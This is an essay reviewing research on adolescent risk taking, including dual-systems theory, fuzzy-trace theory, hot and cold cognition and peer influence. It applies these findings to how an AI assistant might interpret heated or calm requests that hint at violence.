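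They also denied that the model treats reward seeking as bad. A teenager who is unusually keen on rewards might take drugs, but might also work harder at school or try to earn money. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the model makes adolescence sound like a disorder, but it makes the model harder to test, because something else has to explain which of these a teenager with a reactive reward system chooses.

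Pfeifer and Allen had also taken the model to predict that the prefrontal cortex would become more active with age. Strang and colleagues said the model didn't predict this. They argued that teenagers should show less activity than adults on tasks that measure how readily people use self-control, but more on tasks that measure how efficiently they use it, because teenagers have to work harder. That could well be true, but they admitted that it is difficult to tell which of the two a task measures. Until researchers can decide this in advance, either result can count as a sign of immaturity.

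Two years after the critique, Kathryn Mills and colleagues looked for the mismatch in individual brains. Using scans of 33 people taken in childhood, adolescence and early adulthood, they compared the growth of the prefrontal cortex with that of two deeper regions involved in emotion and reward, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Some people showed no mismatch, and its size varied among the rest. The researchers also detected no relationship between the mismatch and the risks participants remembered taking as teenagers. Romer and colleagues count this as evidence against the model, but a study of 33 people that relied on their memories of risk taking could rule out only a fairly strong relationship. It also measured the size of brain regions, which may not show how reactive they are.

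### Following the same people

An average curve may not match the curve of any one person. Each child grows quickly for a year or two, but children do this at different ages, so average height rises more smoothly than any one child's. In the same way, average recklessness could rise temporarily during the teenage years even if most teenagers never went through such a rise.

Meeus and colleagues tested this with 7,558 young Americans whose mothers were taking part in a national survey. Interviewers questioned them every two years between the ages of 12 and 25, although many took part only a few times. Three statements measured sensation seeking, including "I enjoy taking risks", and three measured impulse control. The researchers then looked for groups of people whose scores developed in similar ways.

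The researchers found three groups. In 31% of the sample, sensation seeking was higher than impulse control at every age, although the gap narrowed. In another 37%, the two were about level until mid-adolescence, when impulse control pulled ahead. In the remaining third or so, impulse control was higher throughout. None of the groups matched Steinberg's prediction, in which sensation seeking leads in mid-adolescence and self-control then overtakes it, or Casey's, in which self-control draws level. The researchers didn't test the driven version.

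Some of the results did support the model. Impulse control grew in every group, and the young people whose sensation seeking exceeded their impulse control smoked, drank and used marijuana the most. But their use didn't fall as the gap narrowed, and at 25 it was still higher than in the other groups. This looks more like a lasting difference between people than a phase most teenagers go through.

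Whether someone's sensation seeking is "higher" than their impulse control, however, depends on the wording of the statements. If the questionnaire had said "I love danger", fewer people would have agreed, and the sensation-seeking curve would have been lower. The lasting difference in substance use is therefore more convincing than whether or where the curves crossed.

*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* (Murray, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with 1,522 young people in Zurich, questioned at ages 11, 13, 15, 17 and 20. At each age, participants reported which of seven delinquent acts they had committed in the past year, ranging from fare dodging and stealing at home to vehicle theft and assault.

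Only 7.4% of participants had both a large gap between sensation seeking and self-control and a clear peak in delinquency in mid-adolescence, when they reported about three of the seven acts. Sensation seeking also rose at that age in another 39%, but their delinquency hardly changed. The remaining 54% reported very little delinquency at any age.

The pattern appeared mostly in boys. When Murray and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, they found it in 9.9% of boys and in no group of girls. One analysis found a group of girls with a large gap, but their delinquency rose slowly until age 20 instead of peaking midway.

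In every version of the model, self-control improves during early adolescence, but in Zurich the average self-control score fell from 6.1 at age 11 to 5.3 at 15, on a scale from 2 to 8, and had recovered only to 5.6 by 20. The teenagers may have become more impulsive or more willing to admit it. It's hard to tell which, because the researchers used only two questions to measure each trait.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the dual-systems model describes a small high-risk group, mainly boys, better than it describes normal adolescence. They assumed that the groups were a convenient way to divide a continuous range, so their results don't show that 7.4% of teenagers are a separate type. But in both Zurich and the United States, only a minority of teenagers showed a marked imbalance.

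### How to measure an imbalance

Meisel and colleagues argue that many studies that seemed to support the model never measured an imbalance between sensation seeking and self-control. Some showed that each trait predicts risky behaviour. Others showed that sensation seeking matters more when self-control is low, which statisticians call an interaction. Neither result shows that the gap between the two traits predicts risky behaviour.

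They illustrate this with three imaginary teenagers, whose scores show how far each is above or below average.

| Teenager | Sensation seeking | Self-control | Gap | Predicted risk (interaction method) | Predicted risk (gap method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Bob | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Barbara | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The interaction method uses the equation *risk* = 0.50 + 0.30*S* − 0.15*C* − 0.05*SC*, where *S* is sensation seeking and *C* is self-control. The numbers are made up but plausible. All three teenagers have the same gap between *S* and *C*, so if the gap is what matters, they should be equally likely to take risks. The gap method uses only this difference and gives all three the same score, but the equation gives Bill a much higher score than Barbara.

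Simply subtracting one score from the other requires both to be on the same scale, and errors in measuring them can make the difference unreliable. Meisel and colleagues therefore recommend two more elaborate methods. One estimates the gap after allowing for measurement error and tracks how it changes. The other sorts people into groups by their development, much as Meeus and colleagues and Murray and colleagues did in 2021.

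They tried both on 387 adolescents from western New York state. Neither the size of the gap at ages 12 to 14 nor the way it changed was detectably linked to alcohol or marijuana use up to age 20. Some of the same researchers had earlier used the same tasks with methods like the ones they now criticise, and their results seemed to support the model.

This is a serious objection to the older evidence, but the new result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured the gap only until 14, before the age when it should be largest, and their sample could easily have missed a small effect. A defender of the model could also question whether Bill and Barbara should be equally likely to take risks. Bill finds danger far more exciting than Barbara does, and a strong temptation might overcome strong self-control more often than a weak temptation overcomes weak self-control. But that defender would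 have to specify how temptation and self-control combine, which is what Meisel and colleagues want the model's supporters to do.

### Still in use

According to *Adolescent Emotional Maturation through Divergent Models of Brain Organization* (2016), Steinberg and his colleagues admit that the dual-systems model is an oversimplification but maintain that it helps explain risk taking.

Other researchers continue to apply the dual-systems model. *Shared and Unique Patterns of Dysregulated Dual Systems* (2026) uses it to study problem gaming and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and describes the model as increasingly popular. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (2026) bases its social media recommendations on the claim that reward regions mature at around ages 10 to 15 while control networks develop into the mid-twenties. By contrast, *Social exclusion in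 educational settings and the risk of alienation* (2026) reviews brain research in which different networks, and different measurements of the same network, change at different rates. On that evidence, the model's two curves describe adolescent brain development only very roughly.

On average, thrill seeking seems to peak in the late teens, and self-control generally seems to improve into adulthood. The evidence is much weaker for the model's claim that a temporary gap between the two explains why most teenagers take risks.

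### Risk taking as exploration

Romer and colleagues accept that sensation seeking rises in adolescence, but they don't think it shows a lack of control. Their exploration account treats it mostly as a drive to learn, and their Life-Span Wisdom Model adds a third curve, experience, to the usual two. In this model, exploration peaks in adolescence and self-control peaks around the end of it, while experience keeps accumulating into old age. Adults make better decisions than adolescents largely because they have already tried many things, and this advantage lasts even as their self-control declines.

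Young people who seek more thrills tend to have better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. This is important evidence against the idea that thrill seeking comes from a weak control system, because if it did, thrill seekers should have worse working memory. Impulsive young people, who act without thinking, do tend to have poorer working memory. In a group of young people in Philadelphia, those whose drug use grew between ages 13 and 15 were much more likely to be impulsive than to be thrill seekers. The thrill seekers also tried drugs, but usually didn't increase their use.

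Romer and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of risk taking:

- **Acting without regard to the risk.** This peaks in early adolescence, but mainly in a minority who had weak self-control as children and may still have it as adults.
- **Taking a risk when the odds are known.** This declines from childhood onwards, so teenagers are more cautious than younger children.
- **Taking a risk when the odds are unknown.** Teenagers seem more willing to do this than either children or adults.

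In one experiment, adults disliked unknown odds so much that they would give up a good deal of expected winnings to avoid them. Teenagers were more tolerant of unknown odds and made better choices in purely financial terms. People with little experience have more to learn from trying an option with an uncertain outcome.

Teenagers also appear to respond to information about danger. Monitoring the Future, a US survey that has tracked drug use since 1975, found that in years when young people considered a drug riskier, fewer of them used it. The correlation was −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. These figures compare whole years, so they don't show that individual teenagers weighed the risks. Changes in prices or laws could also have affected both beliefs and behaviour.

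Critics also argue that if a mid-adolescent imbalance caused risky behaviour, the harm should peak in mid-adolescence too. But in the US, smoking and marijuana use peak at around 20, some common sexually transmitted infections at 20 to 24, and alcohol's share of driving deaths at 21 to 34. Supporters of the dual-systems model can fairly reply that older people have more opportunities to take risks, because they can buy alcohol, own cars and stay out without permission. This may also explain why delinquency, which doesn't require a car or proof of age, peaks earlier.

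*The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* (2025), a systematic review, supports part of the exploration account. It warns against automatically treating drinking or sex as a failure of self-control, because teenagers may choose these things deliberately and go to great lengths to do them. Spending three weeks planning how to get into a nightclub, for example, takes self-control. According to the review, teenagers may also lack the knowledge or experience to appreciate the risk.

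The exploration account has had fewer independent tests than the dual-systems model. Murray and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for it had gone into building the theory. Their own study provides separate support, since only a small group showed both a large imbalance and a peak in delinquency, but the theory hadn't predicted how small that group would be. The exploration account could also become as flexible as the dual-systems model, because it is easy to call a risk exploration when nothing bad happens and impulsive when someone gets hurt. To avoid this, researchers have to measure impulsivity beforehand, as the Philadelphia study did.

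### Details and gist

Valerie Reyna, who co-wrote the exploration account, also developed fuzzy-trace theory, which concerns how people think about risk. According to the theory, people store information in two forms. Verbatim memory keeps exact details, such as a probability or a price. Gist memory keeps the basic meaning, which is vaguer but lasts longer and holds up better under stress. As people grow up and gain experience, they rely more on gist.

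Romer and colleagues describe many adolescents as "hyper-rational" because they rely on weighing risks and benefits even more than adults do. For example, a teenager might reason that the chance of getting HIV from one unprotected sexual encounter is low and the benefits are high, so the risk is worth taking. That calculation may even be correct. Most adults don't make it, because they see the risk as one that could ruin their lives, so the exact probability hardly matters to them.

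This account is very different from the dual-systems model. The teenager has thought about the risk, perhaps at length, and decided badly by paying attention to the details, so more self-control wouldn't necessarily help.

Researchers can test a prediction of fuzzy-trace theory with small bets. Suppose people can take $2 or toss a coin for $4 or nothing. The two options pay the same on average, so someone who looks only at the numbers has no reason to prefer either. The gist is that one option definitely pays something and the other may pay nothing, which favours the $2. If people rely more on gist as they get older, they should choose the $2 more often.

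A 2015 analysis led by Ivy Defoe, which combined many laboratory studies, found that risk taking fell with age, especially when people had a safe option. Romer and colleagues stress that imbalance theories hadn't predicted this. Supporters of those theories could answer that a calm choice about two dollars does little to excite the reward system, so it isn't a good test of the risks adolescents take outside the laboratory.

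Romer and colleagues also report that 53 of 55 studies confirmed another of the theory's predictions, that certain false memories become more common as children grow up and rely more on gist. This is strong support for the claim about memory, but it doesn't show that relying too little on gist causes teenagers to take dangerous risks. Other studies, however, have linked gist thinking to the risks people report taking in real life.

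### One question, three explanations

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has just read that mixing bleach and ammonia makes a poisonous gas, and asks an assistant how much gas the mixture would produce in a small bathroom.

If the dual-systems model is right about the teenager, her problem is weak restraint. She knows the mixture is dangerous but finds the idea exciting. She might try it before thinking it through, though she may have lost interest by tomorrow.

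The exploration account instead attributes the teenager's request to inexperience. She wants to find out what would happen. She may also be curious whether the assistant will answer, refuse or tell someone, if she has never asked it such a thing before. If she is like most teenagers, she will learn from the result and move on. There would be more reason to worry if she had been acting without thinking since early childhood.

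According to fuzzy-trace theory, she may be weighing details against each other instead of grasping the gist. Perhaps she has concluded that a capful of each, with the window open, would probably be all right. She lacks the simple adult conviction that nobody should make poisonous gas at home, and more figures wouldn't give her that conviction.

All three explanations could be partly true of the same girl, and her question would read the same whichever was correct. The theories are about people who accept a chance of harm, often to themselves. They don't explain harmful intent, and the studies didn't measure it. Murray and colleagues included assault, but only as part of a score that also covered fare dodging. So knowing why teenagers take risks wouldn't be enough to tell whether this girl wanted to hurt somebody.

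The research describes general trends in groups, but individuals differ vastly in how much risk they take, as the neuroscientist Galván notes about the eleven-country study. *Neurodevelopmental justice* (2026), an article about the criminal responsibility of young people in Puerto Rico, adds that differences in brain maturity don't translate directly into differences in behaviour.

The questionnaire scores from the eleven countries suggest that age is a weak predictor of thrill seeking. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person aged 18 to 21 would score higher than a randomly chosen person aged 26 to 30 about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if age made no difference.

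## Hot and cold cognition

Psychologists use the term hot cognition for thinking under emotion, time pressure or immediate reward, and cold cognition for calm deliberation. The same sixteen-year-old can compare phone contracts sensibly and, an hour later, answer an insult in a group chat with a threat. Many decisions fall somewhere between hot and cold.

If the dual-systems model is right, teenagers should differ most from adults when a decision is hot, because that is when reward seeking is most likely to overpower their self-control. A teenager's furious message might then reveal little about what they will want tomorrow. But most of the evidence comes from games that people play for points.

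### The Columbia Card Task

Bernd Figner and colleagues introduced the Columbia Card Task in 2009 to compare hot and cold decisions within a single game. *Jokers in the deck* (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026), which proposes a new version, describes the rules. The player sees 32 cards face down, in four rows of eight. Most win points, and a few lose a lot of points. Before each round the player learns how many loss cards there are, how many points each one loses and how many each gain card wins. The round ends when the player stops or turns over a loss card.

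In the hot version, players turn over one card at a time, see the result and decide whether to continue. In the cold version, they choose in advance how many cards to turn over and don't see the result until later.

Suppose there is one loss card, which costs 250 points, and each gain card is worth 30. After *k* safe cards, 32 − *k* cards remain, and turning over another changes the score on average by:

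(30 × (31 − *k*) − 250) / (32 − *k*)

The first card is worth about 21 points on average. After 22 safe cards, the next is worth only 2, because the chance of hitting the loss card has risen from 1 in 32 to 1 in 10. After 23, the average is negative, so a player who wants the highest average score should stop there. The best stopping point is the same in both versions, but a player in the hot version has to keep deciding whether to continue as the points add up.

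Figner and colleagues ran four experiments with adolescents aged 13 to 16 and 17 to 19, and with adults. They asked players how they had made their decisions and measured changes in sweating, and both measures indicated that the hot version was more emotional. Adolescents took more risks than adults in the hot version but not in the cold one. In the hot version they also used less of the available information.

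Defoe (2016), in *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking*, put these results on a common scale, along with those of a later, unpublished experiment by Figner's group. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means adolescents took more risks than the other group.

| Comparison | Hot version | Cold version |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents and adults, 2009 experiments | 0.61 and 0.64 | −0.06 and 0.17 |
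| Adolescents and adults, later experiment | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Adolescents and children, later experiment | 0.28 | −0.10 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly half a standard deviation, so a modest difference could have gone undetected in the cold results. But the differences in all three hot comparisons with adults are in the same direction.

*Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers* describes the original hot version as "somewhat rigged". The computer always put the loss cards last, so players who kept going saw one safe card after another. Someone who expects a lucky streak to continue might turn over more cards without liking risk any more than other players. In an experiment in *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*, people turned over about 27 cards on average in the hot version and 13 in the cold one. Their expectations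 about streaks, measured separately, affected play differently in the two versions, though the effect was small. Teenagers and adults faced the same rigged deck, so these expectations would explain the age difference only if teenagers trusted streaks more.

### Adolescents, children and adults in other games

The 2015 meta-analysis led by Defoe pooled 28 experiments that used many different games. Defoe and colleagues counted a choice as risky if its possible outcomes varied more than those of the alternative, so tossing a coin for $4 is riskier than taking a certain $2. A risky choice in this sense isn't necessarily a bad one, since most people are so cautious in these games that someone who takes more risks may win more money.

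Across 23 comparisons, adolescents took more risks than adults, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the difference to 0.21. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would take more risks than a randomly chosen adult about 60% of the time, or about 56% after the correction.

Across 21 comparisons, adolescents took as many risks as children on average, although individual studies varied widely. When a game offered a certain win as an alternative to gambling, adolescents took fewer risks than children. Adolescents aged 11 to 13 took about as many risks as younger children, and slightly more than those aged 14 to 19. These results don't fit the simple idea that the teenage years make people reckless. Defoe suggests that teenagers take more risks than children outside the laboratory because they have more opportunities,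 such as access to a car.

Defoe and colleagues also tested whether the features that make a game hot widened the gap between adolescents and adults. Immediate feedback on wins and losses seemed to widen it by 0.37 standard deviations, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). When they tested feedback without the other features, the estimate was 0.50 and significant. Time pressure, real rewards and odds that changed during a round each made no significant difference.

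The feedback result is less independent of Figner's work than it looks. Only four of the comparisons with adults came from games with delayed feedback, and three comparisons in the analysis used the cold card task, which delays feedback. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that adolescents gamble somewhat more than adults much better than it supports any explanation of why.

### A gap between reasoning and maturity

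Other research compares the ages at which different abilities mature. For *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in the same eleven countries as Steinberg's thrill-seeking research.

They measured cognitive capacity, which they consider the main influence on cold cognition, with two memory tests and a test of how many words people could produce in a minute. They measured psychosocial maturity, which they consider the main influence on hot cognition, in four ways:

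- a questionnaire about resisting pressure from friends
- choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later
- a gambling game in which players could learn to avoid the losing decks
- the time people waited before their first move in a puzzle

Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range. Icenogle and colleagues concluded that people reason like adults several years before they can restrain themselves like adults, a difference they call the maturity gap.

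The cognitive pattern was similar in every country except Jordan. The pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more between countries. Maturity showed no relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya, levelled off during the twenties in the United States, and declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia. In the full sample, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in maturity. The overall trend was also a straight line, which doesn't mark an age at which people become mature, so the age at which someone counts as mature depends on which adults they are compared with.

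Staff tested participants individually, and none of the tests was designed to make anyone angry. The study is good evidence that some abilities develop later than others, but it didn't measure how people of different ages think in a rage.

The age of 16 is uncertain too. Medical Xpress' *Researchers map converging trajectories of cognitive development through adolescence* (2023) describes a study of executive function, which includes the ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks. The study combined four datasets with more than 10,000 participants, 9,151 of them in the largest set. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Maturity* reports that executive function typically matures at around 18, two years after the plateau that Icenogle and colleagues found. Differences between the tests probably explain some of the discrepancy.

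### The legal dispute

The maturity gap became important in American law because the American Psychological Association appeared to contradict itself. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), the association told the US Supreme Court that adolescents could competently make decisions about abortion. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it argued that people who committed murder before turning 18 were too immature to deserve the death penalty. The court abolished the penalty for them, and Justice Antonin Scalia noted the association's change of position in his dissent.

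Steinberg, Elizabeth Cauffman and colleagues defended the association in 2009 with a study of more than 900 Americans aged 10 to 30. They found that reasoning matured by about 16 and psychosocial abilities matured later. They argued that a girl's decision about abortion depends mainly on reasoning, because she usually has time to think and can consult an adult. Teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and with friends around them, when the slower-developing abilities matter more. On this view, the association could be right in both cases.

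Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, objected that the tests had created the gap. If a reasoning test is too easy, most sixteen-year-olds get nearly full marks and seem to have finished developing. A harder test would show them improving into adulthood. Fischer and colleagues argued that different tests could even reverse the result, so that psychosocial abilities appeared to stop developing at 16. They also thought the tests had too little to do with how adolescents live.

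Steinberg and colleagues replied that they had chosen tests of the abilities at issue in the two cases, and that the law needs age limits even though people develop at different rates. Their point about the law is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem with the tests. The eleven-country study extended the research well beyond the United States but couldn't settle the dispute because it reused some of the same tasks. The later age for executive function gives the critics some support, since it suggests that the age at which reasoning seems mature depends on how researchers measure it.

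Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal age limits. One, perhaps 16, would cover decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The other, 18 or later, would cover decisions where these are likely to impair judgement. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* applies the same research to young people's legal responsibility in Latin America.

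### From a heated message to a weak plan

A court knows what the defendant did and has to decide how much to blame them for it. An assistant has a message and has to estimate what its sender might do. The research on hot cognition suggests an argument that a heated message is weaker evidence of a settled plan:

1. Heat shortens deliberation.
2. Wishes that people form without deliberation tend to fade.
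3. A heated request is therefore weaker evidence of a settled plan than a calm request for the same thing, and pausing or slowing the exchange helps, because it gives the wish time to fade.

The card task gives some support to the idea that heat shortens deliberation, since adolescents in the hot version considered less of the information in front of them. Markiewicz and Kubińska (2015), in *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing*, also note that earlier studies found people using less information in hot decisions than in cold ones. But the excitement of winning points is not the same as anger. Anger can make people think about something for longer, so someone who is furious now may have been planning for months.

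An assistant also can't see how someone feels, and their writing may not show it. An enraged person might type one tidy sentence, while someone in a good mood might type in capitals for effect. Typing to a chatbot may itself leave a person calm or heated. Putting a thought into words may slow them down, but the reply arrives within seconds and can prompt another message.

Wishes that haven't become plans tend to fade. Bratman's account of intention gives a reason to expect this, because such wishes involve no commitment to sustain them. Most people who want to hit someone during an argument no longer want to a week later.

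The objection is that impulsive acts also kill. A wish that would have faded by morning is just as dangerous if the person acts on it within ten minutes, with whatever is in the kitchen. The wish may also come back. If a flatmate keeps stealing, for example, each theft may revive the anger and bring the person a little closer to deciding to act. A heated message may therefore be strong evidence of danger even if it is weak evidence of a plan.

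The best evidence that pausing helps comes from gun laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared US states from 1970 to 2014, and estimated in 2017 that making buyers wait a few days for a gun reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Presumably some buyers calmed down before they could collect the gun.

But a waiting period delays someone's access to a gun, whereas a chatbot that pauses withholds only a reply. The person may already have a weapon, or may ask another chatbot. A pause would barely hinder someone who is planning carefully. It could also do harm if the conversation was calming the person down. Slowing the exchange, for instance by asking what happened, avoids that problem, but only if the person is willing to answer. OpenAI plans to end chats with users who appear to be fixating on violence, and sometimes to pause their accounts. If the company publishes what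 those users do afterwards, the results could show whether interruptions help.

Laboratory gambling tasks are very different from chat requests. Players risk only points or prize money from the researchers, and no one else gets hurt. They also choose between options researchers give them, while someone who sends an alarming message has chosen what to ask. Some of the games predict risky behaviour outside the laboratory, according to Defoe. *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers* examines how teenagers' card choices relate to difficulties in controlling their emotions. Those studies don't examine what teenagers type, and no study seems to have tested whether people who send furious requests to a chatbot are less likely to hurt someone than people who make the same requests calmly.

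### Two messages with the same content

An assistant might receive this message: "HE TOOK MY RENT MONEY AGAIN!!! he's in the shower at 7 EVERY morning, how much bleach and ammonia do i need to put him in hospital". Another user might write: "My flatmate has taken my rent money again. He showers at 7 every morning. How much bleach and ammonia would I need to put him in hospital?"

If both users mean what they wrote, they want to injure someone, so the assistant should refuse to give either of them an amount. Tone could affect only the rest of its response. On the argument from heat, the methodical message is more worrying because its writer mentions the shower time calmly, as if working out when to act. In the furious message, the same detail could be part of a rant about the flatmate's habits.

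The difference is smaller than it seems, because calm writing is normal. The novelist would probably ask in the methodical style, and so might a teenager testing whether the assistant refuses. To know how much the tone reveals, a company would need to compare how often the message is calm when the sender goes on to hurt someone and how often it is calm when the sender doesn't.

Tone also affects the two parts of OpenAI's test for a referral, imminence and credibility, differently. Fury may make the threat seem less credible but more imminent, since the writer could act before calming down. The methodical writer may have a more credible plan, but apparently not one to carry out immediately. A company that treated anger as a reason for less concern could therefore miss the more urgent case.

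Asking the furious user what happened with the rent money might slow the conversation down and give the assistant a better idea of the danger. The assistant could ask the methodical user the same question, though a careful planner might have an answer ready. If the furious user sent the methodical version the next morning, that would be more worrying than either message alone, because the wish would have lasted overnight.

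## Peer influence, audiences and jokes

Researchers in the eleven-country studies tested teenagers one at a time, away from their friends. Outside the laboratory, teenagers take many of their risks with other people. Albert, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making*, point out that adolescents typically break the law in groups, while adults more often do it alone. They quote a teenager who would overtake eight cars at once with friends watching but not alone, because doing it alone is "no fun."

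If friends make teenagers take more risks when driving, they may also make them bolder in what they ask an AI system. But the evidence comes from driving games and gambling tasks, and later research found a much smaller effect than the first experiments did.

### Two driving games

Gardner and Steinberg's *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005) describes the first experiment to compare the effect of peers at different ages. The 306 participants were adolescents aged 13 to 16, youths aged 18 to 22, and adults aged 24 and over. The researchers randomly assigned them to take part alone or with two people of their own age. Random assignment matters because teenagers who like risk tend to choose friends who like it too.

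Participants filled in two questionnaires about risk and played a game called Chicken, in which they drove a car as far as possible along a track, knowing that a wall could appear at any point. The three age groups took similar risks when alone. With peers in the room, the adolescents scored twice as high on a measure of risky driving as they did alone, the youths scored about 50% higher, and the adults drove much the same.

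Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking*, looked for the cause in the brain by scanning 14 adolescents, 14 young adults and 12 older adults as they played a different driving game. At each of 20 junctions the light turned yellow, and the player could brake and lose a little time, or keep going and risk losing more in a crash. Faster drivers earned more money.

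Each player had brought two friends. For half the rounds, the friends watched on a monitor in the next room. They told the player over an intercom that they could see the game and had predicted how the player would do. The researchers had asked them not to say anything meant to influence the driving.

The adolescents ran more yellow lights and crashed more often when their friends were watching. The two older groups showed no significant change. Being watched also increased activity in reward-related areas of the adolescents' brains, but made no difference in areas involved in self-control. Chein and colleagues concluded that having friends watch makes a risk more tempting, which fits the dual-systems model.

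The driving results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The direct test of whether friends affected the age groups differently was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.084). The increase in yellow lights run was significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, but would have been borderline on the usual two-sided test. The increase in crashes was clearer, though crashes in this game also depend on luck. Brain activity did differ significantly by age. But with 14 adolescents, a few unusual players could have strongly influenced any of these results.

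Albert and colleagues also describe experiments in which older adolescents wrongly believed that an anonymous person of their own age was watching from another room. They became keener on immediate rewards, but only those who had described themselves as relatively easy for peers to influence gambled more. An unseen, anonymous audience may therefore affect some teenagers.

### A much smaller effect

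The best overall estimate comes from *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (Powers and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 186 results from 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. Adolescents took more risks when peers were watching, but the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent with an audience would take more risks than a randomly chosen adolescent without one about 55% of the time. The 2005 experiment had suggested that an audience could double adolescents' risk taking.

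The results also varied far more than chance would explain. If the meta-analysis estimated that variation correctly, being watched would make adolescents more cautious, on average, in roughly a quarter of the situations researchers have studied.

The peers' attitude explained some of the variation. Being watched had a significant effect only when the peers also expressed support for taking risks. In *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents*, Reynolds found the same pattern in a single experiment, where participants took more risks when peers encouraged them but not when peers were merely present. Romer and colleagues report a similar pattern among teenage drivers, who drive more aggressively with passengers who they think expect it, but no more riskily than usual with passengers who they think don't.

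Peers also influence teenagers by example. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) covers 79 reports and more than 9,500 participants. Its overall effect of 0.47 is larger than the previous estimate but doesn't contradict it, because it includes helpful and antisocial behaviour as well as risk taking, and several forms of influence besides being watched. Adolescents were more likely to do something after seeing peers do it than when peers were simply present or gave them feedback. A teenager who has seen a classmate's screenshot of an outrageous chat might therefore be more likely to try one, though none of these experiments involved chatbots.

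Some careful studies have found no overall effect of an audience. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*, gave a version of the yellow-light game to 327 Dutch pupils with an average age of 13.6. Pupils who played with two classmates ran 33.9% of the lights, and those who played alone ran 33.5%. The game does seem to reflect risk-taking in real life, because pupils who took more risks in it also reported more drinking, delinquency and risky behaviour in traffic. But the "alone" group sat in a classroom with other pupils, wearing headphones and spaced well apart. They may have felt that they had an audience too, if an unseen stranger in another room can count as one.

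*Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences* (Chen, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to having a friend look over a participant's shoulder at a screen. It tested 128 people aged 11 to 22 in pairs of friends on Zoom. Participants chose between a certain $5 and a lottery, sometimes with their camera on and their screen shared so that the friend could watch. Being watched made no additional difference to how choices changed with age. However, the friend's own winnings depended on each choice, so participants had a reason to think about the friend even when the friend wasn't watching.

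### Boys, girls and cautious friends

Among the Dutch pupils, classmates had almost no effect on average, but the effect differed between boys and girls. Boys and girls took similar risks alone, but with classmates the boys took more risks than the girls. Peers seemed to make boys bolder and girls more careful. Neither change was significant by itself, though, and only 79 pupils had completed the game with classmates, so the difference needs replication. Earlier research doesn't settle whether peers influence boys more. In a review cited by Lorenz and Kray (2022) in *Explore with Me*, boys were more susceptible than girls to pressure from deviant peers in only 46% of the studies.

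Lorenz and Kray's own experiment found that an audience reduced risk taking. They asked 184 people aged 8 to 18 to inflate virtual balloons. Each pump added 5 cents to the possible winnings but made the balloon more likely to burst, and if it burst, participants lost the winnings from that balloon. In one round, after a short exchange of chat messages, participants believed that someone of their own age and sex was watching by webcam, though this person didn't exist.

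The participants pumped about as much with the imaginary watcher as without. In a statistical model of their choices, however, being watched made them slightly less willing to take risks and made some of them, mainly the youngest girls, more inclined to try different options. This somewhat supports the idea that teenagers experiment when others are watching. But the model treats less consistent choices as exploration, and a girl who feels self-conscious on camera might also choose less consistently.

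Researchers disagree about whether teenagers are influenced more by bold peers or cautious ones. *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that participants, especially adolescents, gave more weight to other people's safe choices than to their risky ones. Slagter, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*. They had 457 Dutch pupils play the cold version of the Columbia Card Task, in which choosing more cards is riskier, twice. The second time, pupils saw how many cards a friend or a popular classmate had chosen. Pupils raised their own number by almost five on average when the classmate had chosen more cards than they had, but lowered it by less than one when the classmate had chosen fewer. In a third of the cases where the classmate had chosen fewer,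 they chose even more cards than before.

Part of that contrast may exist because the pupils would have become bolder in the second session anyway, perhaps from knowing the game. There was no comparison group to test this, since all the pupils saw a classmate's choice in that session. If they would have turned over about two extra cards regardless, bold and cautious classmates would have had roughly equal influence.

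Peer influence could discourage an alarming request as well as encourage it. A friend reading over someone's shoulder might say, "Don't type that, they'll call the police."

### An audience the assistant can't see

A teenager who asks an AI assistant how to poison somebody may be writing for the assistant, for a friend sitting nearby, or for a group chat that will see a screenshot later. A friend in the room can hear the teenager's tone of voice and knows what led to the question, but the assistant receives only the words. A line such as "my mates say you won't answer this" suggests an audience, but someone who is alone could also type it.

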